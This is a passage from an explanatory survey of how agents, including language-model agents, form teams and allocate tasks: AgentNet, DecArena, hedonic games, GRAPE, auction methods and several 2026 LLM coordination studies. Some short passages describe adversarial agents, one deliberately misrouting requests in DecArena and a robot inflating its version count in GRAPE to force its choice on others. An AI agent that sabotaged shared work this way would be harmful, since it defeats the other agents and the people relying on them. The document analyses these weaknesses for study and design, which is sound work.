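*Online Learning of Coalition Structures by Selfish Agents* studies selfish agents that pool what they learn on a shared data platform. In *Offline Learning of Nash Stable Coalition Structures with Possibly Overlapping Coalitions*, Cohen (2026) studies learning from existing data, where agents may belong to several coalitions.

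### AgentNet: routing from experience

Yang and colleagues' AgentNet applies similar ideas to language models. Each agent keeps two limited memories of its own past steps, one for deciding where tasks should go and one for doing the work. For a new task, it retrieves the most similar past steps and adds them to the prompt, without changing the language model itself.

After each task, the system also updates a weight on every link the task used:

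new weight = α · old weight + (1 − α) · S

S measures how successful the handover was, and α sets how slowly the link's weight changes. All links start with a weight of 1, and the system removes those that fall below a threshold. With α = 0.8 and a threshold of 0.6, three complete failures in a row lower a link's weight to 0.51, so the system removes it. The system uses a similar formula to update each agent's ability scores for skills such as reasoning or language.

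The system is less local than this sounds, and not only because of the opening comparison of all agents mentioned earlier. The published algorithm contains four kinds of decision:

| Decision | Who makes it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent gets the task first | a comparison of all agents | every agent's current abilities |
| Do it, split it or pass it on | the agent holding the task | that agent's own memory |
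| Which agent gets it next | the agent holding the task | the abilities of all the other agents |
| Updating links and abilities | no particular agent | a verdict on how well the task went |

In AgentNet, an agent chooses the next agent from all the others, not just its neighbours, and the formula for this choice doesn't include the link weights. Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran AgentNet in their experiments for *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* and list the weights among the router's inputs, so the code may differ from the formula. AgentNet needs a complete and current directory of abilities, which is what a central registry provides, although Peng, Lin and colleagues treat it as fully decentralised. Yang and colleagues tested at most nine agents, few enough for each to hold a copy of the directory easily, and they say that finding the right agent among hundreds or thousands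 remains a problem.

Learning on practice tasks raised the accuracy of three agents running GPT-4o-mini from 78% to 85% on mathematics, from 76% to 86% on logic puzzles, and from 23% to 32% on calls to software tools. The tool result is less certain, because the main results give 29% for what looks like the same set-up. The practice tasks came from benchmarks with known answers, but a network of companies would have to judge its own successes before it could learn from them.

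Practising on similar questions doesn't always help. Peng and colleagues tested AgentNet with five agents on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. It averaged 84% after practising on logic puzzles and 64% after practising on other MMLU-Pro questions. The 64% is the average of two runs that scored about 46% and 82%, so it mostly reflects how unstable the system was.

### When agents really see only their neighbours

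*DecArena* (Cheng, Rokhlenko and colleagues, 2026) enforces the restriction that AgentNet relaxes. It spreads more than 100,000 artificial tools over a network so that each tool has one owner. A task names the tools it needs, and the agent that receives it can ask only its neighbours, which can answer, refuse or pass the request on. The correct output depends on a secret key held by the tool's owner, so other agents can't guess it.

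| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No memory | 5.2% |
| Memory of past successful requests | 1.1% |
| Learned scores for each tool and neighbour | 5.0% |
| Forward every request to all neighbours | 40.6% |
| GraphHarness | 53.7% |

All five rows use the same model, Qwen3.8 27B. Learning from past requests alone didn't help, probably because there are so many tools that an agent rarely needs the same one twice, and knowing that B once found tool 123 is little help in finding tool 456. GraphHarness, Cheng and colleagues' own method, starts with a warm-up in which neighbours exchange short summaries of what they can reach. After several rounds, an agent knows something about tools several links away, and it then updates that knowledge from experience. With the warm-up alone, agents solved 33.8% of tasks.

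The summaries make agents dependent on their neighbours' honesty. When one agent deliberately sent requests to its least promising neighbour, success fell from 53.7% to 22.5%, and with three such agents it fell to 3.2%. The damage was greatest when these agents were in central positions, such as hubs. GraphHarness updates its memory after failed requests, but the other agents still did not learn to route around them.

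## Switching teams until no agent wants to move

Agents can also form teams by switching, without recruiting. Each agent starts alone or in a team and moves whenever it would do better in another team, until no agent would gain by moving. This assumes each agent can tell how much it would gain from joining any team, which it may have learned from experience.

### Three kinds of stability

In a hedonic game, each agent ranks the teams it could belong to and ignores how the others divide up. Zech and Bullinger (2025), in *Deviation Dynamics in Cardinal Hedonic Games*, study what happens when one agent at a time moves to another team or goes off alone while the others stay put. Three common definitions of stability differ in which moves they allow:

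- A division is Nash-stable if no agent would gain by moving.
- It is individually stable if no agent would gain by moving to a team that would accept it, meaning that none of that team's members would lose.
- It is in the core if no group of agents could form a new team in which every one of them gains.

Suppose four agents can choose between two tasks that pay 12 and 6, and the agents on each task split its reward equally. If all four start on the first task, each earns 3. Any of them could earn 6 alone on the second, so one moves, and the three left behind now earn 4 each. If a second agent moved, it would earn only 3, and so would the first one if it came back. Having three agents on the first task and one on the second is therefore Nash-stable.

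Two agents on each task would be individually stable but not Nash-stable. Each agent on the second task earns 3 and could earn 4 by moving to the first. But the two agents already there would drop from 6 to 4, so they would refuse to let it join.

Some games have no Nash-stable division. Suppose D wants to work with C, but C prefers to work alone. If they are together, C leaves, and if they are apart, D joins C, so they never settle. If C can refuse D, the two stay apart, and that division is individually stable and in the core.

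A stable division can also be a poor one. Suppose B and E each earn 3 working alone, and a joint task would give them 5 each if both work on it and nothing otherwise. Whichever moves first drops from 3 to 0 until the other follows, so neither moves, and they earn 6 in total instead of 10. This division is not in the core, because B and E would both gain by moving together. Any task that needs several capabilities has the same problem, since the first agents to arrive can't finish it.

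The order of moves can also affect whether the switching ends. Suppose A, B and C each earn 3 with a favourite partner, 2 with the other partner, 1 if all three work together and 0 alone. A's favourite is B, B's is C, and C's is A. A and B start as a team, and C starts alone. If C moves first, it joins them, and the team of three is Nash-stable because any agent that left would work alone and earn 0. If B moves first, it leaves A for C. C may then leave B for A, and A may leave C for B, which puts all three back where they started.

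| Division | Nash-stable | Individually stable | In the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and D apart | no | yes | yes |
| B and E working alone | yes | yes | no |
| B and E on the joint task | yes | yes | yes |
| A, B and C all together | yes | yes | no |

It is hard to tell in advance whether a game has a stable division. Coralio Ballester proved that this is NP-complete for all three kinds of stability, according to *Core stability in hedonic coalition formation* (2012). Zech and Bullinger show that it is also hard to decide whether switching can end, or must end, from a given starting point. Their proofs cover three common ways to combine an agent's opinions of individual teammates into its gain from a team, such as adding or averaging them.

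### When switching has to end

One way to guarantee that switching ends is to let an agent move only if nobody in the team it leaves or the team it joins would lose. Each move then helps the mover and hurts nobody, so the agents' total gain rises. The agents therefore can't return to an earlier division into teams, and since there are only finitely many divisions, they must stop.

Agents can keep switching teams for a very long time. Zech and Bullinger prove that if agents judge a team by adding up their opinions of their teammates, and all start alone, some sequence of moves always reaches a point where no agent wants to move, in a number of steps proportional to the number of agents. But it isn't clear how to find that sequence efficiently, and a badly chosen one can take exponentially many steps.

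The same reasoning can work when agents move without permission, but with a potential function in place of the total gain. This function assigns each division a number that rises whenever an agent moves for its own benefit. If a game has such a function, switching must end, and the final division is Nash-stable.

For the tasks that pay 12 and 6, the potential is the sum, over both tasks, of

reward × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/p)

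where p is the number of agents on the task. An agent that joins as the p-th member earns the reward divided by p, which is exactly the term it adds to the sum. An agent that leaves removes exactly what it was earning. The potential therefore changes by the mover's own gain.

| Agents on the first and second task | Each earns on the first | Each earns on the second | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
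| 4 and 0 | 3 | – | 25 |
| 3 and 1 | 4 | 6 | 28 |
| 2 and 2 | 6 | 3 | 27 |
| 1 and 3 | 12 | 2 | 23 |
| 0 and 4 | – | 1.50 | 12.50 |

From any starting point, the agents switch teams until the potential reaches 28, then stop. The potential doesn't measure how well the group does, because the agents earn 18 in total in each of the three middle rows.

*The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures* (Bogomolnaia and Jackson, 2002) used a potential for games in which each agent adds up its opinions of its teammates. When every two agents value each other equally, the potential is the sum of these values over all pairs that share a team. As *Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (2026) notes, this proves that every such game has a Nash-stable division into teams. The proof doesn't cover C and D, because they don't value each other equally, but it does cover the agents in Cohen and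 Agmon's learning algorithm, which have to value each other equally.

The argument also assumes that agents move one at a time. If all four agents on the first task see at the same moment that one agent alone on the second would earn 6, they all move and earn 1.50 each. They then see that one agent alone on the first task would earn 12, so they all move back, and this can go on forever. Without a controller, the agents need some way of taking turns.

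### GRAPE: agreeing on one version of the teams

Jang, Shin and Tsourdos (2017), in *Anonymous Hedonic Game for Task Allocation in a Large-Scale Multiple Agent System*, solve this for swarms of robots with an algorithm called GRAPE. Each robot does at most one task at a time, and several can share a task. A robot knows what it would gain from each task with any number of co-workers, but not what the other robots would gain. It can message only its neighbours, but the network must connect all the robots, directly or through others.

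Each robot keeps three things: its own copy of the whole division, a count of how many times that version has changed, and a random number between 0 and 1. It then repeats these steps:

1. Find the best task to be on, assuming that all the other robots stay where its copy puts them.
2. If that task is strictly better than its current one, move there in its copy, add 1 to the count and draw a new random number.
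3. Send the copy, the count and the random number to its neighbours, and receive theirs.
4. Adopt the version with the highest count, or the highest random number if the counts are equal.
5. If it has adopted someone else's version, go back to step 1. Otherwise keep sending the current version.

When all four agents want to leave the first task, each writes a version in which it alone has moved. All four versions have a count of 1, so the highest random number breaks the tie. If the numbers are 0.31, 0.78, 0.12 and 0.55, the second agent's version wins. The other three adopt it, which cancels their own moves, and then find that staying is worth 4 and following the second agent would be worth 3.

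The robots therefore agree on a division without a vote or an auctioneer, and without revealing their preferences. They must share everyone's current assignment, though, so each message gets longer as the swarm grows. The rule also relies on honest counts. A robot that adds 1,000 to its count can impose its version on the others, and can do it again whenever they move away from it. Jang and colleagues suggest that swarms from different organisations could use GRAPE together, and dishonest counts would matter there.

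### What GRAPE requires and guarantees

GRAPE requires that no robot ever prefers more co-workers on a task to fewer, a condition Jang and colleagues call "single-peaked at one". The tasks with rewards of 12 and 6 satisfy it because each agent's share shrinks as more agents join. D violates it because it prefers to have co-workers, and the joint task for B and E also violates it.

Under this condition, a Nash-stable division always exists. The proof adds one robot at a time to a division that is already stable. The new robot joins its favourite team and may crowd out one member. That member moves and may crowd out another, but a robot that has crowded out another never needs to move again. With n robots, the chain therefore ends after at most n moves. Building the swarm from one robot takes at most 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 moves, which is 10 for four robots and 51,360 for 320. If information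 has to travel across the network, the number of rounds can grow by a factor of up to the network's diameter, which is the number of links between the two robots furthest apart.

This bound assumes a particular order of moves, but GRAPE lets all the robots choose from the start. Jang and colleagues argue that this only removes unnecessary moves, but that isn't always true. In 1996 Igal Milchtaich studied games of the same kind, in which agents share resources, dislike crowding and have different preferences. He showed that agents who take turns moving to their best option can repeat the same cycle of moves forever, although some sequence of such moves always leads to a stable outcome. GRAPE's random numbers make an endless cycle extremely unlikely, but the bound doesn't limit how long the robots might take.

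In three simulated runs with 320 robots and 5 tasks, the robots needed between 1,295 and 1,380 moves, less than 3% of the bound. When Jang and colleagues cut off up to 80% of the robots at random in each round, the number of moves stayed about the same, but the robots took more rounds to finish.

GRAPE also guarantees at least half of the best possible total gain if two conditions hold:

- No robot prefers more co-workers to fewer.
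- A team's total gain never falls when another robot joins.

To prove this, Jang and colleagues imagine adding a copy of every robot to the stable division, with each copy joining the team its original would have in the best division. By the second condition, this enlarged swarm gains at least as much as the best division. The original robots gain no more than before, because their teams have only grown. Each copy gains no more than its original, because otherwise the original would have moved to the copy's team. The enlarged swarm therefore gains at most twice as much as the stable division, so the stable division gains at least half as much as the best one.

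Switching can end with a total close to half the best possible. Suppose ten robots have one task worth 10 and nine tasks worth 0.99 each. If they all share the first task, each earns 1, and none would gain by switching. Their total is 10, but with one robot on each task it would be 18.91.

The second condition is easy to break. In one of the two kinds of task that Jang and colleagues simulated, the reward falls once the team exceeds a certain size, so the 50% guarantee doesn't apply. They also give a more general bound, which can be calculated once the division is stable by anyone who knows all the robots' gains. In the larger simulations, this bound averaged above 60% to 70%. For each kind of task, they also checked every possible assignment in 100 small cases with 12 robots and 3 tasks, and GRAPE was nearly always close to the best.

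### Tasks that need a minimum number of agents

Jang and colleagues also have a fix for tasks like B and E's, which are worthless below a certain team size. Until the team is large enough, the robots act on a made-up gain. This makes any task that still needs members look better to them than any task that already has enough.

The joint task could appear to B and E to give a reward of 4 when it has one or two members. That is more than the 3 each earns alone, so B moves, E follows, and both then earn the real 5. The method works if there are enough robots to meet every task's minimum. If there are too few, some may end up on a task without enough robots to finish it and earn nothing.

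Someone has to supply the made-up gains, presumably whoever programs the robots. A robot that cares only about what it really earns would ignore them and wait for the other to go first. A company that owns all the agents can program them to accept the made-up gains. Agents with different owners would need another incentive, such as a payment to B if E never arrives.

The minimum is also only a headcount. GRAPE treats all robots as equally useful, so it can require three agents for A's task but can't require that they be a searcher, a coder and a checker.

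### Agreeing by comparing bids

*Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) uses bids to reach agreement in a fleet of vehicles without an auctioneer. In its consensus-based bundle algorithm, an agent can take several tasks, but each task goes to only one agent. Agents pick tasks greedily and bid the score that each task would add to what they have already picked. Each agent keeps a list of the highest bid it knows of for every task and who made it, and passes this list to its neighbours. An agent that learns of a higher bid for one of its tasks gives that task up.

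Suppose D scores checking at 6 and coding at 5, and values whichever task it picks second at 1 less. It bids 6 for checking and 4 for coding. E bids 7 for checking. When D hears about E's bid, it gives up checking. It also withdraws its bid for coding, because it bid 4 on the assumption that it would also do the checking. D then bids 5 for coding and wins that task if nobody bids more.

This process always ends with at most one agent on each task if no task becomes more valuable to an agent as that agent takes on other tasks. If the agents also score tasks from the same accurate information, their total score is at least half the best possible. GRAPE has the same bound, but under different conditions.

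GRAPE settles disagreements by comparing whole versions of the division and keeping the one with the most changes, whoever benefits. The bundle algorithm settles each task separately and gives it to the highest bidder. It therefore needs scores that are comparable across agents, and an agent can cheat by exaggerating its own. An agent can also lose a task it would rather keep, so the outcome need not be Nash-stable.

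The bundle algorithm can assemble a team if someone first splits the job into coding, checking and other parts. Agents bid on each part as a separate task, and the winners form the team. But an agent could win the coding even if nobody bids on the checking, and the program would go unchecked.

### Ten thousand robots

In GRAPE, each robot has to keep track of every other robot's assignment, which becomes burdensome in very large swarms. Pusalkar and Adams reduce this burden by letting a few leaders play the game for everyone else. Robots with the same set of capabilities choose a leader from their group at random, and the leader assigns the whole group. With ten capabilities and one or two per robot, there are at most 55 leaders, however many robots there are.

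A task's value is highest when it has exactly the capabilities it needs. Each leader finds the task where its robots would add the most value and sends as many as the task still needs, up to the number it has left. The leaders then compare versions of the assignment using GRAPE's counts and random numbers. Each move raises the total value of all tasks by exactly the amount the moving leader gains, so the total is a potential function and the process must end.

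Pusalkar and Adams compared their algorithm, LN-GRAPE-S, with GRAPE-S and LeaderGRAPE-S. GRAPE-S extends GRAPE to robots with different capabilities, and every robot decides for itself. In LeaderGRAPE-S, a leader for each capability coordinates its robots, which still run GRAPE-S within each group. The tests used 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 robots and up to half as many tasks, with 25 random problems for each setting. The table shows the averages for 10,000 robots with two capabilities each.

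| Tasks | GRAPE-S | LeaderGRAPE-S | LN-GRAPE-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 h 2 min, 3,341 MB | 57 min, 960 MB | 49 s, 0.58 MB |
| 1,000 | 43 h, 4,888 MB | 5 h 53 min, 960 MB | 1 h 54 min, 3.66 MB |
| 5,000 | 107 h 13 min, 5,706 MB | 8 h 44 min, 960 MB | 24 h 30 min, 6.50 MB |

Across all settings, LN-GRAPE-S sent on average 825 times less data than GRAPE-S and 121 times less than LeaderGRAPE-S. It was also 29 times faster than GRAPE-S on average. With 5,000 tasks, however, it took almost three times as long as LeaderGRAPE-S. Each task in that setting needs only about two robots, so a leader can't assign robots in large batches. The paper's main claim, optimal solutions for 10,000 robots in under two hours, holds for up to 1,000 tasks but not for 5,000.

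The teams met all the tasks' requirements in every setting except the one with 1,000 robots, 10 tasks and two capabilities per robot, where they averaged 89.5% of the possible value and got 63% in the worst case. A leader that sends a robot for one of its capabilities also supplies the other, even if the task doesn't need it. LeaderGRAPE-S uses only one capability per robot on a task, and it found the best solution every time.

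All the tests ran as centralised simulations with instant messages between any two robots, so they don't show how the algorithms perform with slow or broken links. GRAPE-S also ran on a different computer from the other two, which may account for some of the difference in speed, though it doesn't affect the difference in data.

The savings come from leaving most of the robots out of the decision. These followers have no preferences of their own and go where their leader sends them. A leader may control a thousand robots, but Pusalkar and Adams leave replacing a failed leader to future work.

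The method also needs many robots with identical capabilities. If robots could have up to five of the ten capabilities, there would be 637 possible groups, each with its own leader. Agents from different companies might nearly all have different skills, and almost every agent would then be its own leader. The method would better suit a company that runs thousands of copies of a few agents.

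## Language models deciding which team to join

A robot running GRAPE can calculate what it would gain from every move, but a language model decides whether to change teams based on a description, and it may answer differently the next time. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) test whether hedonic games between language model agents end in stable teams.

### What a team is worth

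Guo, Wu and Yiu use six agents, two each on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all models from 2024. They tested each model on 100 questions in each of three skills, which gives every agent a capability profile of three scores between 0 and 1. A team's score in a skill is that of its best member. Its value is

v(S) = score(S) − 0.15 · |S|^1.3

where |S| is the number of members. The second term is the cost of coordination, which is 0.15 for one agent, 0.37 for two, 0.63 for three and 0.91 for four. Members share the value equally.

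In the paper's worked example, agent 1 gets 0.31 alone, while a pair gets 0.21, or about 0.10 per agent. Agent 1 should therefore work alone, as should all six agents in the experiment. The last two columns of the table show the average of the three skills and the result of the formula.

| Agent | Maths | Facts | Logic | Gets alone | Gets in its best pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (GPT-4) | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
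| 2 (GPT-4) | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| 3 (Claude 3) | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 4 (Claude 3) | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| 5 (Llama 3) | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| 6 (Llama 3) | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

The result doesn't depend on how much each skill counts. A pair with perfect scores would have 0.63 to share, or 0.32 each, and larger teams have less. The lowest score in the table is 0.55, so every agent gets at least 0.40 alone. Any agent in a team gains by leaving, and no agent gains by joining one, so the only Nash-stable division has every agent working alone.

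Even if coordination were free, each agent would get more alone than in a pair. The best pair would share 0.75, or 0.375 each, while the weakest agent would get 0.66 alone. The main reason is that the agents are too similar for a partner to add much, and a pair has to split the value equally. In the five-agent example, by contrast, A would earn nothing alone.

### How reliably a model ranks two teams

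Guo, Wu and Yiu don't assume that a model always recognises the better team. In their account, the chance that it does rises with the gap between the two values:

chance of choosing the better team = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap/ε))

Here ε measures how unreliable the model is. When the gap equals ε, the model chooses correctly 73% of the time. The estimated ε is 0.14 for Claude 3, 0.15 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for Llama 3. With ε at 0.15 and a gap of 0.08, the model chooses correctly 63% of the time, only somewhat better than a coin toss.

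They prove that switching ends in a Nash-stable division if the total value of all teams is a potential function and ε is less than half the smallest gap between any two values an agent could get. They put that gap at 0.082, so ε would have to be below about 0.04, and every model's ε is far above that. The 0.082 figure also looks too large. By the formula, with the skills weighted equally, agent 1 gets 0.182 with agent 2 and 0.185 with agent 3, a gap of 0.003.

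### The Coalition-of-Thought prompt

To make the models' answers more dependable, Guo, Wu and Yiu wrote a prompt called Coalition-of-Thought. It takes an agent that is comparing its current team with another one through five steps:

1. List what the members of each team can do.
2. Look for skills that complement each other, and for gaps and overlaps.
3. Estimate how well each team would do the task.
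4. Assess how much coordination each team would need.
5. State a preference for the current team, the other team or neither.

The prompt gives the model each team's best score in every skill but not the cost formula, so the model has to guess how much an extra member adds to the cost.

In one sample answer, agent 1 was in a team with agent 2 and was considering joining agents 3, 5 and 6. It estimated its current team's performance at 0.42 and cost at 0.44, and the other team's at 0.51 and 0.64. It then gave its own share as 0.14 in the current team and 0.13 in the other. Neither share follows from these estimates, because each team's cost is higher than its performance. The formula gives 0.18 in the current team and −0.04 in the other. Agent 1 was right to stay in its current team rather than join the other, but it would have got 0.57 alone.

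### The experiment

Each episode starts with a question and a division of the six agents into teams. In every round the agents see the question and the current teams, and one agent may move. The episode ends when no agent wants to move. If that hasn't happened after 30 rounds, the episode ends and counts as unstable. Guo, Wu and Yiu ran 400 episodes for each of six methods. Consistency is how often a model gives the same preference when asked again, and accuracy is how often a team's majority answer is right.

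| Method | Stable outcomes | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random teams | 28.3% | – | 0.58 |
| Greedy choice of the highest share | 52.1% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Plain question | 41.8% | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Several attempts at reasoning, then a majority vote | 62.7% | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2% | 0.86 | 0.81 |

Guo, Wu and Yiu also removed the steps one at a time. Removing the step on complementary skills lowered the stable share by 7.8 points. Removing the step on coordination cost lowered it by only 2.4 points, although in the formula the coordination cost of a second member is much larger than what that member adds.

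Stability was harder to reach with more agents. With Coalition-of-Thought, four agents reached a stable outcome in 82.3% of episodes, compared with 64.8% for eight agents and 57.2% for ten.

### What the 73.2% measures

Guo, Wu and Yiu tested whether an outcome was stable by asking each agent three times whether it would rather be in each of the other teams or alone, and taking the majority answer. An outcome counted as Nash-stable if no agent's majority answer was to move. The check therefore concerns the preferences the models declared, which don't match the stated values.

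Two of the paper's other results confirm this. The six agents formed 2.8 teams on average, and there would be six teams if each agent were on its own, so at most 36% of episodes can have ended that way. Under the formula, only one of the 203 possible divisions is stable, so about 0.5% of randomly chosen divisions should be stable, but the paper reports 28.3%.

Unreliable judgement doesn't explain the mismatch either. For agent 1, working alone beats its best pair by 0.38. With ε at 0.15, a model should identify working alone as the better option about 93% of the time. More likely, the models based their choices on something other than the formula, since the prompt didn't include it.

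The 73.2% result means that agents using Coalition-of-Thought usually stood by their final teams when asked again. This is an improvement over asking a plain question, and it matters because a team can't start work while its members keep changing their minds. But a model that makes the same mistake every time also tends to pass, because an episode ends when the agents decline to move, and the check then repeats much the same question.

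The accuracy column is better evidence that the teams were useful, because the questions have known answers. Coalition-of-Thought scored 0.81, well above the 0.72 for a plain question. This gap may mean that the formula undervalues teams and the models were right to form them. However, the study doesn't report what happens when all six agents vote together, so it can't show that choosing teams was worth the extra effort.

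### The consistency bound

Since the guarantee doesn't apply to these models, Guo, Wu and Yiu calculate a minimum probability of a stable outcome from how consistent the agents are. They count about 15 decisions in an episode, of which five are close calls. With Coalition-of-Thought, an agent is consistent on a close call with probability 0.86 and on an easy one with probability 0.98. If all the decisions are consistent, the agents reach a stable division with probability 0.90. Treating the decisions as independent gives

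0.86⁵ × 0.98¹⁰ × 0.90 ≈ 0.35

The observed 73.2% is well above this bound, which Guo, Wu and Yiu regard as support for their account. The support is weak because almost any explanation is compatible with a result above such a low minimum. They also took the 0.90 from the experiment itself. The theory alone guarantees only 0.38 at that point, which lowers the bound to 0.14, and even random teams did twice as well as that.

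They also fit a line to five methods and find that consistency predicts the stable share almost perfectly. But across those methods, the quality of the models' judgements rises so closely with consistency that the effects of the two can't be separated.

Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon*, reports the same three percentages (73.2%, 58.4% and 41.8%) for a different experiment, with groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents. This is hard to reconcile with the paper, which reports 82.3% for four agents and 64.8% for eight. For the three group sizes to average 73.2%, sixteen agents would have to reach about 72.5%, better than eight. The thesis also uses a different bound, which subtracts an error rate for every agent. With the thesis's GPT-4 error rate of 0.157, that bound is already below zero for eight agents. Until someone repeats the experiment, it is safer to rely on the ranking of the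 prompts than on the exact percentages.

### Steady preferences that don't depend on ability

A model can also consistently prefer certain partners for reasons other than ability. In *Not Birds of a Feather*, Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 choose one of six partners for a task. They told the model that all six had the same model, tools, knowledge, speed and cost, and differed only in personality. In 150 trials, it picked the conscientious partner 103 times, the open-minded one 33 times and the anxious one 14 times. It never picked the extraverted, agreeable or balanced partner. For creative tasks, it always chose the open-minded partner.

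Wang and colleagues recorded only these choices and didn't have the partners do the tasks, so their study doesn't show whether the choices would make teams better. The choices might be sensible, since personality can affect how a team works. An agent described as friendly could lose work to an equally able one described as careful, whether or not this helps the team. In the five-agent example, E might get the checking work because its card calls it meticulous.

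### Settling conflicts without negotiation

Agents that choose for themselves often compete for the same thing. GRAPE settles these conflicts with version counts and random numbers. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026) tests whether language models can settle them if each model works out separately which one should give way.

Two to six robots move on a 20 × 20 grid with obstacles, and each has to reach a different goal. The aim is for the last robot to arrive as early as possible. Every robot has its own copy of the same language model and sees the whole map, including all the distances. Each ranks the goals, and the robots exchange their rankings once. If several want the same goal or the same cell, they follow these rules:

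1. Each robot asks its own model which of them should have it, without knowing the others' answers.
2. If all the answers agree, the named robot gets it, and the others take their next choice or wait.
3. If they disagree, the robots wait one step and ask again, with the candidates listed in reverse order.
4. If they still disagree, they wait another step and a random draw decides.

Suppose robot 1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, and robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. Robot 1 is closer to G, but if it goes there, robot 2 needs 8 steps to reach H. If robot 2 goes to G and robot 1 goes to H, both arrive within 5 steps. The prompt includes a table of these results, with penalties if both robots claim the goal or neither does.

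Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek tested seven small open models on 100 maps, five times each, which produced 8,511 conflicts. For comparison, they repeated every run with the same initial rankings and a fixed rule that the lowest-numbered robot always wins.

| Model | Agreed at the first attempt | Needed a random draw | Steps, lowest number wins | Steps, models decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 99.0% | 0.0% | 14.06 | 13.78 |
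| Gemma 4 E4B | 96.6% | 0.3% | 14.37 | 13.74 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.9% | 0.9% | 18.13 | 15.37 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 90.9% | 0.9% | 16.21 | 14.77 |
| Phi-4 14B | 90.2% | 0.6% | 15.26 | 14.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.7% | 9.3% | 18.16 | 17.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% | 16.3% | 18.26 | 17.36 |

The two Gemma models came close to the best possible assignment, which takes 13.17 steps on average. Two robots that picked at random would agree half the time, and robots using Llama 3.1 did little better, disagreeing on 39% of conflicts. Asking again about those conflicts didn't help much, as they still disagreed on about 41% of them.

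Agreement alone isn't enough for a good result. Qwen2.5-VL reached agreement in nearly 96% of conflicts, but it had more than twice as many conflicts as the Gemma models because its initial rankings were worse.

The fixed rule always produces agreement, so the models only improve the choice of winner. All the robots have the same table of distances, so an ordinary program on each one could pick the best result from the table and break ties by number. The robots would then agree every time without calling a model. Such a program would probably beat all seven models at settling conflicts, but Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek don't include this comparison. The models are more likely to be useful where nobody can write down a table like this, for example when two coding agents both want to fix the same bug.

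### Why copies may find it easier

All the robots in a run used the same model, and their prompts said so. The model ran at temperature 0, so it picked its most likely output each time. The prompts differed only in which robot was answering, so it isn't surprising that the answers usually matched.

The wording of the question in the prompt also matters, because the robots need different goals and copies of the same model can be bad at making different choices. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models by having copies of each play one-round games without communicating. Scores ran from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the worst result that equilibrium play would give. Several open models did well when both players gained by choosing the same action, but scored below −0.5 when they gained by choosing different ones. The robots' prompt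 avoids this problem by asking which robot should get the goal, so every robot can give the same answer. Each then uses that answer to work out its own, different action.

The same trick could help agents choose teams. If B and D each consider only whether to join A as the coder, they may both join or both stay away. If each instead asks which of them should join, exactly one will join as long as their answers match.

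Copies of a model don't always agree, even when they only need to make matching choices. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) uses a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and can signal to a partner with a light. Both players gain 10 if the partner guesses the animal and lose 10 if the guess is wrong. Nothing in the game says whether "on" means cat or dog, so the safe choice is to show the partner the animal, which lowers the score by 5 and leaves them with 5. Gemini 3 Pro always used "on" for cat and coordinated well with itself. GPT-5.2, playing as its partner, thought it natural that "on" meant dog.

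When Hayler and colleagues then told the models that they were playing with an identical copy, GPT-5.2 did worse. It showed its partner the animal only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. Otherwise it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the signal carried no information. A model can therefore wrongly believe that its copy will understand it. In the robots' conflicts one answer is usually better than the others, so two different models might well agree by calculating correctly, but no one has tested that in the goal study's setting.

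### Teams of different models

Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, tested teams of different language models in a survival game called ALEM. Three agents explore, gather materials, build and fight, and they can message each other. Some jobs need two or three of them to act at the same moment or in quick succession. The researchers compared the performance of each of six mixed teams with the average performance of its three models when each played with copies of itself.

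All six mixed teams scored lower on the jobs that need coordination, by 3.3 percentage points on average. Five of the six scored higher on the rest of the game, where the average gain was 1.1 points. The coordination loss is large relative to the scores, which are low. One team, which combined Gemini 3.1 Pro with two sizes of Gemma 4, had a baseline of 11.9% but scored 5.0% in one arrangement of roles and 8.6% in another. Both scores were lower than any of the three models got when teamed with its own copies. Six teams in one game is a small sample, and Tessera and colleagues call their results initial evidence.

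In Guo, Wu and Yiu's experiments, mixing models barely reduced stability relative to the average of the single-model groups, the comparison Tessera and colleagues use. The mixed group's stability was 73.2%, against an average of 74.0% for groups made up only of GPT-4 (78.5%), Claude 3 (81.2%) or Llama 3 (62.3%). Its accuracy was 0.81, against a single-model average of 0.73. Mixing may have done so little harm because declaring a preference for a team is much easier than acting at the same moment.

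The effect of mixing also depends on which models are involved. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) describes four models playing the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if they cooperate. The three larger models always cooperated with each other and with copies of themselves. When any of them played the smallest model, which tends to defect, both ended up defecting.

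Agents from different companies could agree in advance how to handle such situations. Hayler and colleagues wrote a short set of principles for every agent's prompt, telling it to avoid any signal or division of roles that would work equally well reversed. With these principles, the models in the cat-and-dog game consistently gave up some reward to take the safe option. The principles also made agents too cautious in games where they could have worked out a shared signal as they played.

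## Self-selected teams compared with teams picked by a coordinator

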